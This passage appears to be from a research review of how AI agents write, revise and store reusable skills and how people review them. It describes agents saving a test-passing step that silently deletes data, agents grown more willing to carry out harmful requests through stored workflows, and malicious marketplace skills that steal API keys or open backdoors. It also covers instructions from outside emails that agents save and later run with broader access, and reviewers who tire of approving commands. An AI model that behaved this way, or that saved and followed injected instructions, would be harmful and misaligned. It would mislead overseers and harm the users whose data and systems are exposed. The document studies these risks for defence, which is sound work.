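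The choice of tasks explains much of the large gain in the last row. Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that their agent usually failed without a skill and could solve with a human-written one. The agent passed 10.2% of the test cases without a skill and 74.5% with the human-written skills, which left a lot of room for even a mediocre skill to help. Skills that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in one pass raised the pass rate to 30.3%.

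Apart from this result and the current SkillsBench figures, the estimates range from −2.6 to +4.0 points. An agent's first draft of a skill therefore helps little on average, though there's no good evidence that it usually does serious harm.

### Agents that test and revise their skills

The picture changes when agents try out their skills and repair them. SkillEvolver does this in two rounds, on a practice version of the task:

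1. The agent in charge writes four different plans, and four fresh agents each attempt the practice task with one of them.
2. The agent in charge compares the successful attempts with the failed ones and writes down what the successful agents knew or did.
3. A separate session, which cannot see the first agent's reasoning, audits the skill. It looks for answers copied from the practice task, claims that no attempt supports, and instructions that a fresh agent would overlook. If it finds a problem, the agent in charge revises the skill.
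4. In the second round, four fresh agents attempt the practice task with the new skill, and their failures guide the next revision and audit.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the finished skills on a different version of each task, using Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. On 83 SkillsBench tasks, the agent passed 29.9% of attempts without a skill, 43.6% with curated skills and 56.9% with SkillEvolver's. SkillEvolver's pass rate was 48.2% after one round, so the second round contributed most of its lead over the curated skills. The whole process cost $3.92 per task.

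Skill∞ leaves more decisions to the agent. The agent reads the record of earlier versions, runs the current skill on the practice task and looks for the cause of each failure. It then writes one or two new versions, stating for each what it observed, what it changed, what effect it expects and what result would prove it wrong. After testing the new versions, the agent sends them to a second agent, which rejects any that change nothing of substance, never get loaded or are unusable. The first agent then chooses a version to continue from, or stops. It may write at most four new versions per skill.

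These working instructions are themselves a skill, and Tao and colleagues first let the agent improve them by the same method. After one improvement, the agent could choose a new version that scored no better than the old one only if the test run showed progress on the fault that version was meant to fix.

With the model GPT-6 Luna in Codex, Skill∞ scored 60.7% on the same 83 tasks, compared with 56.4% for curated skills and 45.5% for the agent without a skill. When Tao and colleagues used the original instructions instead of the improved ones, the score was 55.9%, slightly below the curated skills. Skill∞ also scored higher than curated skills with another model (66.5% against 61.2%) and with another harness (56.9% against 53.3%).

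Information from outside the agent seems to be what matters. Both systems learn from tests that pass or fail each attempt. Zhong and colleagues tried a loop without such tests, in which the agent reread its own attempt and revised the skill using its own judgement. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the skills, this loop lowered the pass rate from 30.3% to 26.5%.

### Where curated skills still win

SkillEvolver's skills did better than curated skills on average, but the results varied by task: they scored higher on 24 tasks, tied on 38 and scored lower on 21. Zhang and colleagues found that curated skills typically did better where a task depended on a specialised notation or convention of its field. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, which used a newer model, SkillEvolver averaged 54.5%, below the 56.4% for curated skills.

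In the main Skill∞ experiment, curated skills scored higher than Skill∞ in cybersecurity (68.6% against 51.4%), natural science (67.1% against 57.1%) and finance (37.8% against 26.7%). In finance, Skill∞ also scored below the 28.9% that the agent achieved with no skill. Natural science was the only one of these domains where curated skills scored higher in all three combinations of model and harness.

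Skill∞'s overall lead of 4.3 points over curated skills also depends heavily on mathematics, where it scored 92% and curated skills scored 40%. This domain has only five tasks, and without them the lead shrinks to about 1.3 points.

The conditions also favoured the revision loops. Their agents practised on a task closely related to the test task and could read the practice task's tests and reference solution. The people who wrote the curated skills worked independently of the benchmark, wrote for a whole class of problems, and were not allowed to include task-specific answers. A fairer comparison would give a human expert the same practice task, the same tests and a few hours, but neither paper did this.

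Both loops also need a test of whether a result is correct, and Tao and colleagues limit their claims to domains where one exists. In those domains, automatic testing could remove many bad drafts before a person reads them. The company with the sales report has no such test. If it tested only whether the script finishes without an error, a revision loop would keep the instruction to delete rows, because deleting them makes the test pass.

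### From curation to approval

People supplied the content of the curated skills in these studies or picked the skills from a large pool, rather than approving drafts written by agents. The results therefore don't show whether review gates help, even though skills from people do well and untested skills from agents do not. Some of the SkillsBench skills may have started as AI drafts in public repositories, but the comparison doesn't separate these from the rest.

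A reviewer who can only approve or reject a draft cannot improve it. In an invented example, agents write one skill for each of 100 tasks. Forty of the skills raise the success rate on their task by 10 points, 30 change nothing, and 30 lower it by 12 points. Without review, the average change is (40 × 10 − 30 × 12) / 100 = +0.4 points, about the same as in the finance study. A perfect reviewer rejects the 30 harmful skills, which raises the average across all 100 tasks to +4 points. This is the most that rejecting drafts can achieve here, and it is far below the 16 points that curated skills add.

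Real reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer rejects 60% of the harmful drafts and 10% of the useful ones, the average is 0.9 × 4 − 0.4 × 3.6, or about +2.2 points.

The benefit of a gate thus depends on how much the drafts differ. If each of the 100 skills raised the success rate by 0.4 points, the average would be the same, and rejecting drafts would achieve nothing. The published averages don't show how much individual skills differ. In the finance study, the effect of self-written skills ranged from −0.043 on one type of task to +0.054 on another, but each of these numbers is also an average over many skills.

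The experiments also left out human involvement, so they don't show what it adds. Anthropic's skill-creator normally involves a person at several points. Zhang and colleagues replaced the person at each point with an AI agent that designs tests, grades results or analyses them, and Tao and colleagues used a version that runs without human interaction. The effect of the automatic reviewers is unknown too, because the main comparisons removed SkillEvolver's second round and Skill∞'s improved instructions but kept the reviewers. Tao and colleagues still recommend that someone check what such skills do, and when agents load them, before using them.

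### An experiment on approval itself

An experiment on approval would start from one set of agent-written drafts and compare how agents perform with each of the following:

| Group | Skills available to the agent |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | Every draft |
| C | Only the drafts that a person approved |
| D | The same number of drafts as in C, chosen at random |
| E | Drafts that a person could correct before approving them |
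| F | Skills that people of similar expertise wrote from scratch |

When a reviewer rejects a draft, the agent attempts that task without a skill, so a wrong rejection counts against the gate. The difference between C and B measures the effect of approval, and the difference between C and D shows whether the reviewer's judgement matters or the agent just does better with fewer skills. E minus C measures the value of corrections, and F minus E measures what people add when they write the skill themselves. Reviewers should see only what they would see at a real gate, not the tests, and the experiment should record the minutes they spend on each draft.

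None of the studies above includes groups C, D or E. In the closest experiment, by Zhong and colleagues, a simulated expert who knew the human-written skill answered the agent's questions after failed attempts, without revealing the skill. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the writer, the pass rate was 34.0%, compared with 30.3% for skills written in one pass, a difference of about four of the 100 test cases. The expert gave advice but did not approve or reject anything.

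The same study suggests that reading a skill can be a poor guide to how well it works. A language model rated the texts for completeness, precision, consistency and reusability, and gave the human-written skills 53.0 points out of 100 and Haiku's one-pass skills 51.5. Yet the human-written skills led to success more than twice as often. The two sets differed far more in how many of the essential points they covered, 93% against 41%. The model had a list of these points, which people approving skills do not have. The list was drawn partly from the human-written skills, which favoured those skills.

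## What goes wrong in a skill library nobody reviews

With the default settings of Hermes or OpenClaw, an agent can fill its skill library without anyone reading what it saves. The agent can save mistakes, like the deleted telephone orders, and these accumulate. An outsider can also get a harmful skill into the library, either by publishing one that users install or by feeding the agent material that it turns into a skill. The evidence on mistakes comes from experiments with agents that learn from their own work, while the evidence on sabotage comes mostly from public marketplaces.

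### Skill technical debt

Programmers use "technical debt" to mean shortcuts in a program that make later work on it harder. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) applies the idea to skill libraries. It defines "skill technical debt" as lasting faults that may not break any single skill but make it harder for the agent to find the right skill, combine it with others or carry it out. Examples include duplicates, missing checks, outdated instructions, and outputs that no longer fit the next skill's input.

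Suppose the sales agent later writes a monthly-revenue skill with the same deletion step, and a forecast skill that reads the column "total" from the weekly report. A user notices that telephone orders are missing, corrects the weekly skill and renames the column "total with phone orders". The monthly skill still deletes the orders, and the forecast skill can no longer find the column "total". Someone who reviewed only the correction to the weekly skill would see nothing wrong with it.

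Agents seldom fix such problems themselves. When a skill fails, the agent may work around the fault for that task and leave the library unchanged. *Skill-V* (2026) makes the same criticism of systems that build skill libraries during training, saying that they add new skills after failures but rarely revisit old ones.

SkillOps is a maintenance program that cleans a library before an agent uses it. It gives every skill five scores between 0 and 1:

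- U, utility: the share of recent calls in which the skill succeeded
- R, redundancy: how many near-duplicates it has
- C, compatibility: how well its inputs and outputs fit the skills it connects to
- F, failure risk: how often it has failed
- G, validation gap: 1 if the skill has no check on its result, otherwise 0

The health of the library is the average over all skills of this sum, here scaled to run from 0 to 1:

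(U + (1 − R) + C + (1 − F) + (1 − G)) / 5

The program then merges duplicates, repairs or retires failing skills, and adds missing checks and converters between mismatched skills. Its rules need almost no calls to a language model, so maintenance takes little compute. But the original sales-report skill would get a perfect score because it succeeds every Monday, never reports a failure, has no duplicate and includes a check.

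### The SkillOps experiment

Song and colleagues tested SkillOps on 185 tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent's plan matched the reference sequence of actions exactly. All agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a library of 200 skills. The researchers programmed the competing agents themselves. In a separate test, they changed only these agents' library, replacing it with one that SkillOps had cleaned.

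| Agent | How it chooses skills | Success rate | Change with a cleaned library |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Reads the whole library in its prompt | 12.8% | 0.0 |
| SkillWeaver | Checks and repairs skills during the task | 50.3% | +2.5 |
| Hybrid retrieval | Searches by keyword and similarity | 58.2% | +2.9 |
| Graph of Skills style | Follows dependencies between skills | 61.1% | +0.8 |
| Language-model planner | Asks the model to rank the skills | 70.6% | +0.5 |
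| SkillOps | Matches inputs and outputs, with maintenance | 79.5% | |

The last column better isolates the effect of maintenance, and the gains there are at most 2.9 points. SkillOps' lead of almost nine points over the planner is a poor measure of the harm from technical debt, because SkillOps also plans its tasks differently. The 200 skills were all curated, with no added faults, and when the planner received the same structured task details as SkillOps, both reached 79.5%.

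Song and colleagues also enlarged the library to 2,000 skills, mostly by adding damaged copies, and raised the damaged share from 15% to 90%. The hybrid retrieval agent fell from 43.4% to 35.9%, the other competing agents lost at most 2.1 points, and SkillOps stayed at about 80%. In another version of the test, every agent received the structured task details, and most of the competing agents did better with the larger library, presumably because it also held more usable skills.

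Judging by these numbers, technical debt seems to lower performance by a few percentage points, mainly for agents that choose skills by simple search. Even this estimate is uncertain because, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, half of the library was synthetic and tests on real, long-running agents are still missing. The undamaged skills came from SkillsBench, so they had little to do with housework.

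A library can also become too large for the agent to search well, even if every skill is correct. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose the right skill more than 90% of the time from libraries of up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time from 200. Newer models vary widely. *SkillCoach* (2026) added irrelevant skills to a library until selection became clearly worse, which took about 26 for one model and about 195 for another. *Skill-Use* (2026) found that the main drop came between one skill and ten, with little change up to 30, and that agents mostly failed by loading no skill at all. A reviewer therefore has reason to reject a correct proposal if the library already contains a similar skill.

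### Agents that become less safe through harmless work

Stored experience can change how an agent responds to dangerous requests, even if it contains nothing dangerous. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested this with seven models in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026). The agents first completed harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household, and the system condensed their work into short reusable workflows. Zhao and colleagues then gave the agents harmful requests, let them retrieve the three most relevant workflows at each step, and measured how many of the requests the agents carried out.

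On a test of harmful requests to web-browsing agents, the share rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o, from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 48% to 61% for DeepSeek-V3.2. It rose for all seven models on all three tests in the study.

Longer prompts can also change a model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control in which they replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful web requests, compared with 51% when it kept its experience, so the difference came from the content of the experience. In the cases where an agent had switched from a safe to an unsafe response, most of the retrieved workflows contained steps for completing a task but no reason to stop. Adding memories of refused requests reduced the harm, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks.

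A reviewer would rightly approve each of these workflows, since each is harmless on its own, but unsafe behaviour increased as the agent retrieved more of them. Reviewing proposals one by one cannot reveal this effect, although testing the agent with its whole library could. The experiment used memory entries rather than SKILL.md files, and its models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the effect in current skill libraries is unknown.

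A single misleading success can also make an agent less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent over 100 rounds and tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. The sales agent made the same kind of mistake when it assumed its report was correct because the script had finished without an error.

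Shao and colleagues also studied small programs that agents write and keep. Eight models each attempted 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, and the agent could write a program for it. The second was similar but potentially dangerous, such as unpacking an archive that might contain a malicious file path. A language model judged that, on average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In 34.5% of all cases, the saved program was flawed. In the other 31%, the program was sound, but the agent used it without a check that the new situation required.

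A careful reviewer could find a flaw in the program, but in nearly half of the unsafe cases the program deserved approval and the danger arose only in a later task. For a similar reason, Badhe and colleagues consider skills only partly verifiable before use, but fixed workflows fully verifiable.

### The ClawHub incident

Harmful skills from outsiders became a large problem in early 2026 on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper with a case study of OpenClaw, reports that anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill there at the time. The security firm Koi Security audited 2,857 skills and reported 341 as malicious. As the marketplace grew beyond 10,700 skills, the antivirus company Bitdefender counted more than 824 malicious ones, and later reports put the total at 1,184. A single account published 354 of them.

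The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* describes skills that led to trojans and data-stealing programs, including Atomic Stealer, which attacks Apple computers. The Hacker News reported that others opened backdoors for remote access. *ASTELD* mentions a weather assistant that stole API keys, the secret codes programs use to log in to online services. The published counts cover skills, so they don't show how many people installed one or lost data.

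OpenClaw responded by working with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google. For each new skill, ClawHub computes a hash and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If the hash is unknown, VirusTotal analyses the files, partly with a language model. ClawHub automatically approves skills that VirusTotal rates benign, adds a warning to those it rates suspicious and blocks downloads of those it rates malicious. Because a skill can change after approval, ClawHub also rescans all active skills every day. Signed-in users can report suspicious skills too.

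This system scans skills but does not require a person to read them before publication. OpenClaw cautioned that the scans were "not a silver bullet". Scanners also often disagree. *After the Party* (2026) found that three scanners gave conflicting results on 23,702 of the 61,990 ClawHub skills that all three had covered.

### How common harmful skills are on marketplaces

For the most recent large count, *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues collected 66,157 skills from ClawHub. They scanned the skills with their own tool, checked the suspicious ones by running and reading them, and confirmed 627 as malicious, slightly under 1%. They must have collected the skills after the new scans began, because ClawHub had only 48,682 skills in March, according to *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026).

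Two earlier studies covered several marketplaces and found lower rates. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills by observing their behaviour. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 by manual review, 262 of them on three marketplaces that already had security checks.

| Count | Where | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
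| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | Several marketplaces | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | Seven marketplaces | About 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ClawHub | 66,157 | 627 | 0.95% |

The shares differ by a factor of more than 70, partly because a few people can upload harmful skills in bulk. One actor accounted for 54.1% of the malicious activity in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, so a count depends heavily on whether it is taken before or after a marketplace removes such a batch. All the figures may also be too low. The three later studies confirmed only skills that their tools had flagged, and a snapshot leaves out anything the marketplace has already deleted. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) notes this second bias in its own data.

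The much higher percentages reported in the press usually count skills with careless security flaws as well as malicious ones. The security firm Snyk, for example, found at least one security issue in 1,467 of 3,984 skills (37%), but confirmed malicious content in only 76 (1.9%).

None of these percentages applies to skills an agent writes for itself. Marketplace skills come from strangers, some of whom want to steal passwords, while an agent that writes down how it built a sales report has no such aim. But a bad skill from either source can do the same damage once the agent loads it, because the agent's privileges don't depend on who wrote the skill. The Hacker News quotes security researcher Ian Ahl as saying that, unlike browser extensions, "these agents operate with the full privileges you grant them".

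### Harmful tasks that become skills

An agent can write a harmful skill itself, so an attacker doesn't need a marketplace to spread one. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to automatically send local configuration files to a team address and to save this as the standard procedure. Such files often contain passwords. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard setup on a new copy of the project, and the agent loads the skill and sends the files to the outside address again.

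To test how often this happens, Mao and colleagues gave agents 18 tasks in groups of three, alternating between harmful tasks and related harmless ones. The agents updated their skills after each group. The researchers then deleted everything except the skill library and gave each agent three harmless tasks in a new session. They ran 25 such sequences with Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw, combining each agent with five methods for writing skills. They also tested Hermes with its built-in method, for a total of 21 combinations.

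All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 loaded them in the new session, and 15 did harm there. On average, the agents did harm in 13.1% of the final tasks. When Mao and colleagues replaced the earlier harmful tasks with harmless ones, the rate fell to 1.5%. This drop doesn't contradict the finding that harmless experience makes agents less safe, because the experiment behind that finding measured responses to harmful requests, while the final requests here were harmless.

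A few harmful tasks were enough to raise the harm rate in the new session. In a closer look at two combinations, the rate was 16.0% without any harmful tasks, 35.3% after the first three and 41.3% after all nine. The 16.0% is far above the average of 1.5%, which shows how much the results vary.

The unsafe steps would probably also get past many reviewers. A language model rated how legitimate the steps looked on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave about 4 to those from the methods that most often carried harm into the new session. No humans rated the steps.

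The experiment was harsher than ordinary use. Half of the 18 learning tasks were harmful, and all agents ran on MiniMax-M2.7, a model that carried out about half of the harmful tasks even without saved skills. A model that refused more of them would have fewer harmful successes to save as skills.

Mao and colleagues also tried an automatic defence that removes unsafe passages when the agent writes a skill and ranks risky skills lower when the agent searches for one. On OpenClaw, the harm rate fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of final tasks the agent completed also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. With a second version, which kept a repair only if the skill still worked on harmless test tasks, the harm rate was 5.3% and the agent completed 52.0% of the final tasks.

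### Whether a saved skill gives an agent new power

One objection to reviewing skills is that a skill adds nothing to what the agent can already do. An agent that can run commands can delete files or send data with or without a skill, so approving the text file seems to protect against very little.

The premise is correct, but a skill changes how often the agent misuses its power. Suppose that without a skill, the sales agent would delete the rows without a currency on one Monday in ten, producing about five wrong reports a year. If the agent saves the deletion as a skill and follows it every week, all 52 reports are wrong. In general, if the agent makes a mistake with probability p without the skill and follows the saved skill with probability r, saving the mistake multiplies the harm by r/p. Saving a rare mistake therefore does much more damage than saving one the agent would make nearly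 every time anyway.

The experiment by Mao and colleagues supports this reply. In the final session, agents with and without saved skills had the same tools and permissions, but the harm rate stayed close to zero for those without. Only the skill library had carried over from the earlier tasks.

A saved skill can also reach people who weren't involved in the original session. In a shared library like Merge's, a mistake in one department's skill can spread to every other department. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes systems that share skills between users and cites a warning that harmful influence can spread from agent to agent after the attacker has lost access.

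Saving a skill can give new power to someone other than the agent. A customer who emails a company cannot run commands on its computers. But if the agent saves an instruction from that email as a skill and later follows it while working for the finance department, the agent carries out the customer's instruction with the finance department's access.

The objection is still a good argument for restricting what agents can do. An agent without access to the payroll system cannot leak salaries, whichever skill it loads. However, such limits would not have stopped the sales-report skill.

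## Why the number of approvals a reviewer can give limits quality

Even a reviewer who knows about the telephone orders has only so many minutes a day for reading drafts. The argument that this limits the quality of a skill library has three steps:

1. Agents can propose skills faster than people can read them.
2. People who review in a hurry, or who review the same kind of thing again and again, catch fewer faults.
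3. A reviewer with a fixed amount of time must therefore let good skills wait or admit more bad ones.

The studies below are of programmers reviewing code and users approving single commands, not of people approving skills. They support the first step better than the second.

### How a queue of proposals grows

Little's law, a result from queueing theory, connects the length of a queue with the time spent in it. If the queue stays about the same length over time, then

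number waiting = decisions per day × average wait in days

If a reviewer decides on 20 proposals a day and 50 are usually waiting, the average wait is 2.5 days. The order in which the reviewer takes them doesn't change this average. To keep the average wait to a day or less, a company must keep this queue at 20 or below.

A queue forms even when the reviewer can keep up on average, because proposals arrive in bursts. In the simplest textbook model, arrivals and reading times both vary at random. If a reviewer can decide m proposals a day and receives a per day, each proposal takes an average of 1/(m − a) days from arrival to decision. With m = 20, that is a tenth of a day if 10 proposals arrive daily, half a day if 18 do, and a full day if 19 do. If 20 or more arrive daily, the wait keeps growing.

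It is uncertain whether agents propose that many skills, because neither the product documentation nor the experiments described so far give the number of proposals per day. OpenClaw's background review makes at most one change each time it runs, so a person with one agent may get a handful of drafts a day and can read them all. A company with several hundred employees, each with an agent that learns, could get hundreds a day.

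### A company whose code output tripled

Code review offers a well-measured parallel. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before they are merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

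The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The way the company reviewed code changed as well:

| Share of pull requests with | At first | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
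| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is consistent with a limit on how much careful review a person can do. A comment is only a rough sign of care, though, because someone can read a change closely and have nothing to add.

After the mandate, AI-authored pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. But the company handled most of the extra volume by letting changes through without a human reviewer, an option that the third step of the argument leaves out. In a skill library, this would mean accepting about a third of the proposals without human review.

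*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such traces. The gap disappeared when the paper weighted the results by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. The review rate fell below 30% for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably because they run many agents at once. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the paper could detect any use of AI, so agents can explain only part of the difference.

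### More output without a visible fall in quality

He and colleagues' results also suggest that quality need not fall when output grows. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same repository.

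He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests of all kinds, 2.6-fold compared with 1.8-fold. They could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old defects or new ones in AI-written code. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they don't rule out a slower decline, because their measures miss undiscovered defects.

This last limitation matters more for skills than for code. Companies revert a code change after a test fails, a customer complains or a colleague spots the mistake. People may not notice that a sales report is 3% too low, so a library could fill up with skills that make such errors while its revert rate stayed flat. The company also had an automated reviewer checking most changes, which a skill library may lack. Still, a rise in volume alone is not enough evidence that faster approval fills a library with bad skills.

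### Approving one command after another

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on repeated approval. Claude Code traditionally asks its user for permission before running a command that could change something. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew was a coding study, but didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

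These numbers have several limitations. Anthropic published them to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything of their own. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% describe different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. The testers also judged single commands, which take seconds to read, while a skill takes minutes.

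Even if the study's results are taken at face value, fatigue plays a limited role. About 83% of the testers who saw the dangerous command early still approved it. If a company gave its reviewers few enough prompts to keep them always fresh, the catch rate in this setting would rise from 13.6% to about 17%. Most of the misses must have another cause, such as reviewers expecting the prompts to be harmless.

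In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. The number of users who avoid the prompts altogether is more revealing. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Users of a skill gate can do much the same, for instance with the Hermes command that approves all waiting proposals at once.

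### Whether a skill is more like a command or a plan

People treat some requests for approval differently. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting a task. If reviewers treat skills as they treat plans, the results on commands are too pessimistic.

A skill looks much more like a plan than a command. Skills and plans both describe several steps in ordinary language, which leads a reviewer to ask whether this is the right way to do the work. Plans also arrive less often than commands, so they interrupt the reviewer less.

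Reviewing a skill differs from reviewing a plan, however. Users who read a plan have just asked for the task, know what they want from it and will soon see the result. A skill proposal arrives after the task is finished. It concerns future tasks that the reviewer may never see, and rejecting it brings no immediate benefit. Some products also present a skill much like a command, as DotCraft does and OpenClaw did in July. A reviewer who sees such a prompt between two permission requests will probably treat it as another one.

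Users may reject a plan because it is too long or because they have changed their minds, so a 39% rejection rate doesn't mean that they find the faults in plans. To measure how often users catch faulty plans, somebody would have to plant some and count how many of them users stop.

### Faults that cause no error

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted faults of the kind found in the sales-report skill. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that the checks missed in two. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

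Participants repaired the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. In one task, which was to add up a customer's charges, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. As in the sales report, the program ran normally and produced a wrong total. Participants repaired this defect in 75% of attempts but repaired another in only 8%, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

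In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did more than accept the passing check, but often what they did could not have revealed the problem, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 40 attempts they tested something that could plausibly go wrong in that particular task, and the test exposed the defect in 35 of these. Of those 35, participants recognised the defect in 30 and repaired it in 26. They repaired the defect in two more attempts by other means. Of the 43 failures, 29 happened because the participant never tested a risk specific to the task.

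Reviewers seem to miss more defects when they spend less time on a review, but the study can't show how much time matters. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on attempts in which they repaired the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on attempts in which they didn't. Part of that difference must be the time it took to make the repair.

The study also provides the best reason to doubt that a reviewer's catch rate is fixed. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. In the second half they repaired 51% of the silent defects, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but more of their checks targeted real risks, and they understood the results better. Practice may explain some of the gain. Reviewers of skills seldom get such feedback, because a silent defect they approve usually goes unnoticed.

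Noticing an obvious failure may also help reviewers repair silent defects for a short while. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing checks, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the group with a correct task in between, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

### Whether reviewers grow laxer with practice

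Long-term studies of code review disagree on whether people relax as they review more work by agents. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in public projects. Reviewers gave approval in 30.1% of the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% of the later half. Between the first and the last tenth of their reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

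Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would have inspected the code as closely as before and commented just as much. This isn't convincing, because reviewers mostly comment on problems, and even a careful reviewer would find fewer of them in better code. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. A later paper, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), supports the habituation explanation with a new analysis of the comments' wording, but it uses the same data, so it doesn't settle the question.

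As people gained experience, the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suspect that a growing backlog caused the delay. If they are right, reviewers fell behind and also became less strict, two outcomes that are alternatives in the argument.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend. In their sample of public projects, the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human-written ones. Both findings could be true if more pull requests are being reviewed but each review is becoming less thorough.

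Agarwal and colleagues warn that such results can reverse depending on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent. If that developer counts as independent, agents' work gets more independent review than people's work does; otherwise it gets less. The same question arises for skills. In Hermes and OpenClaw, the person who approves a draft is normally the user whose agent wrote it, and who was satisfied with the task it came from. In Merge, an employee's submission goes to an administrator.

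### A simulation in which more review is less safe

If people do get worse with every approval, asking them about everything could be more dangerous than asking them about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. A program scores 125 actions of a coding agent for risk. Actions below a certain score run immediately, and the others go to a simulated reviewer. This reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first C that arrive. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further action, down to a minimum of 20%. For the nth action, the catch rate is

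r(n) = 1 if n ≤ C, otherwise max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (n − C))

With C = 25, the reviewer reaches the minimum at the 65th action. If all 125 actions need approval, the last 60 get almost no protection. Turan varied the threshold to find the safest setting for three values of C:

| C | Safest share of actions to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at this share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
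|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

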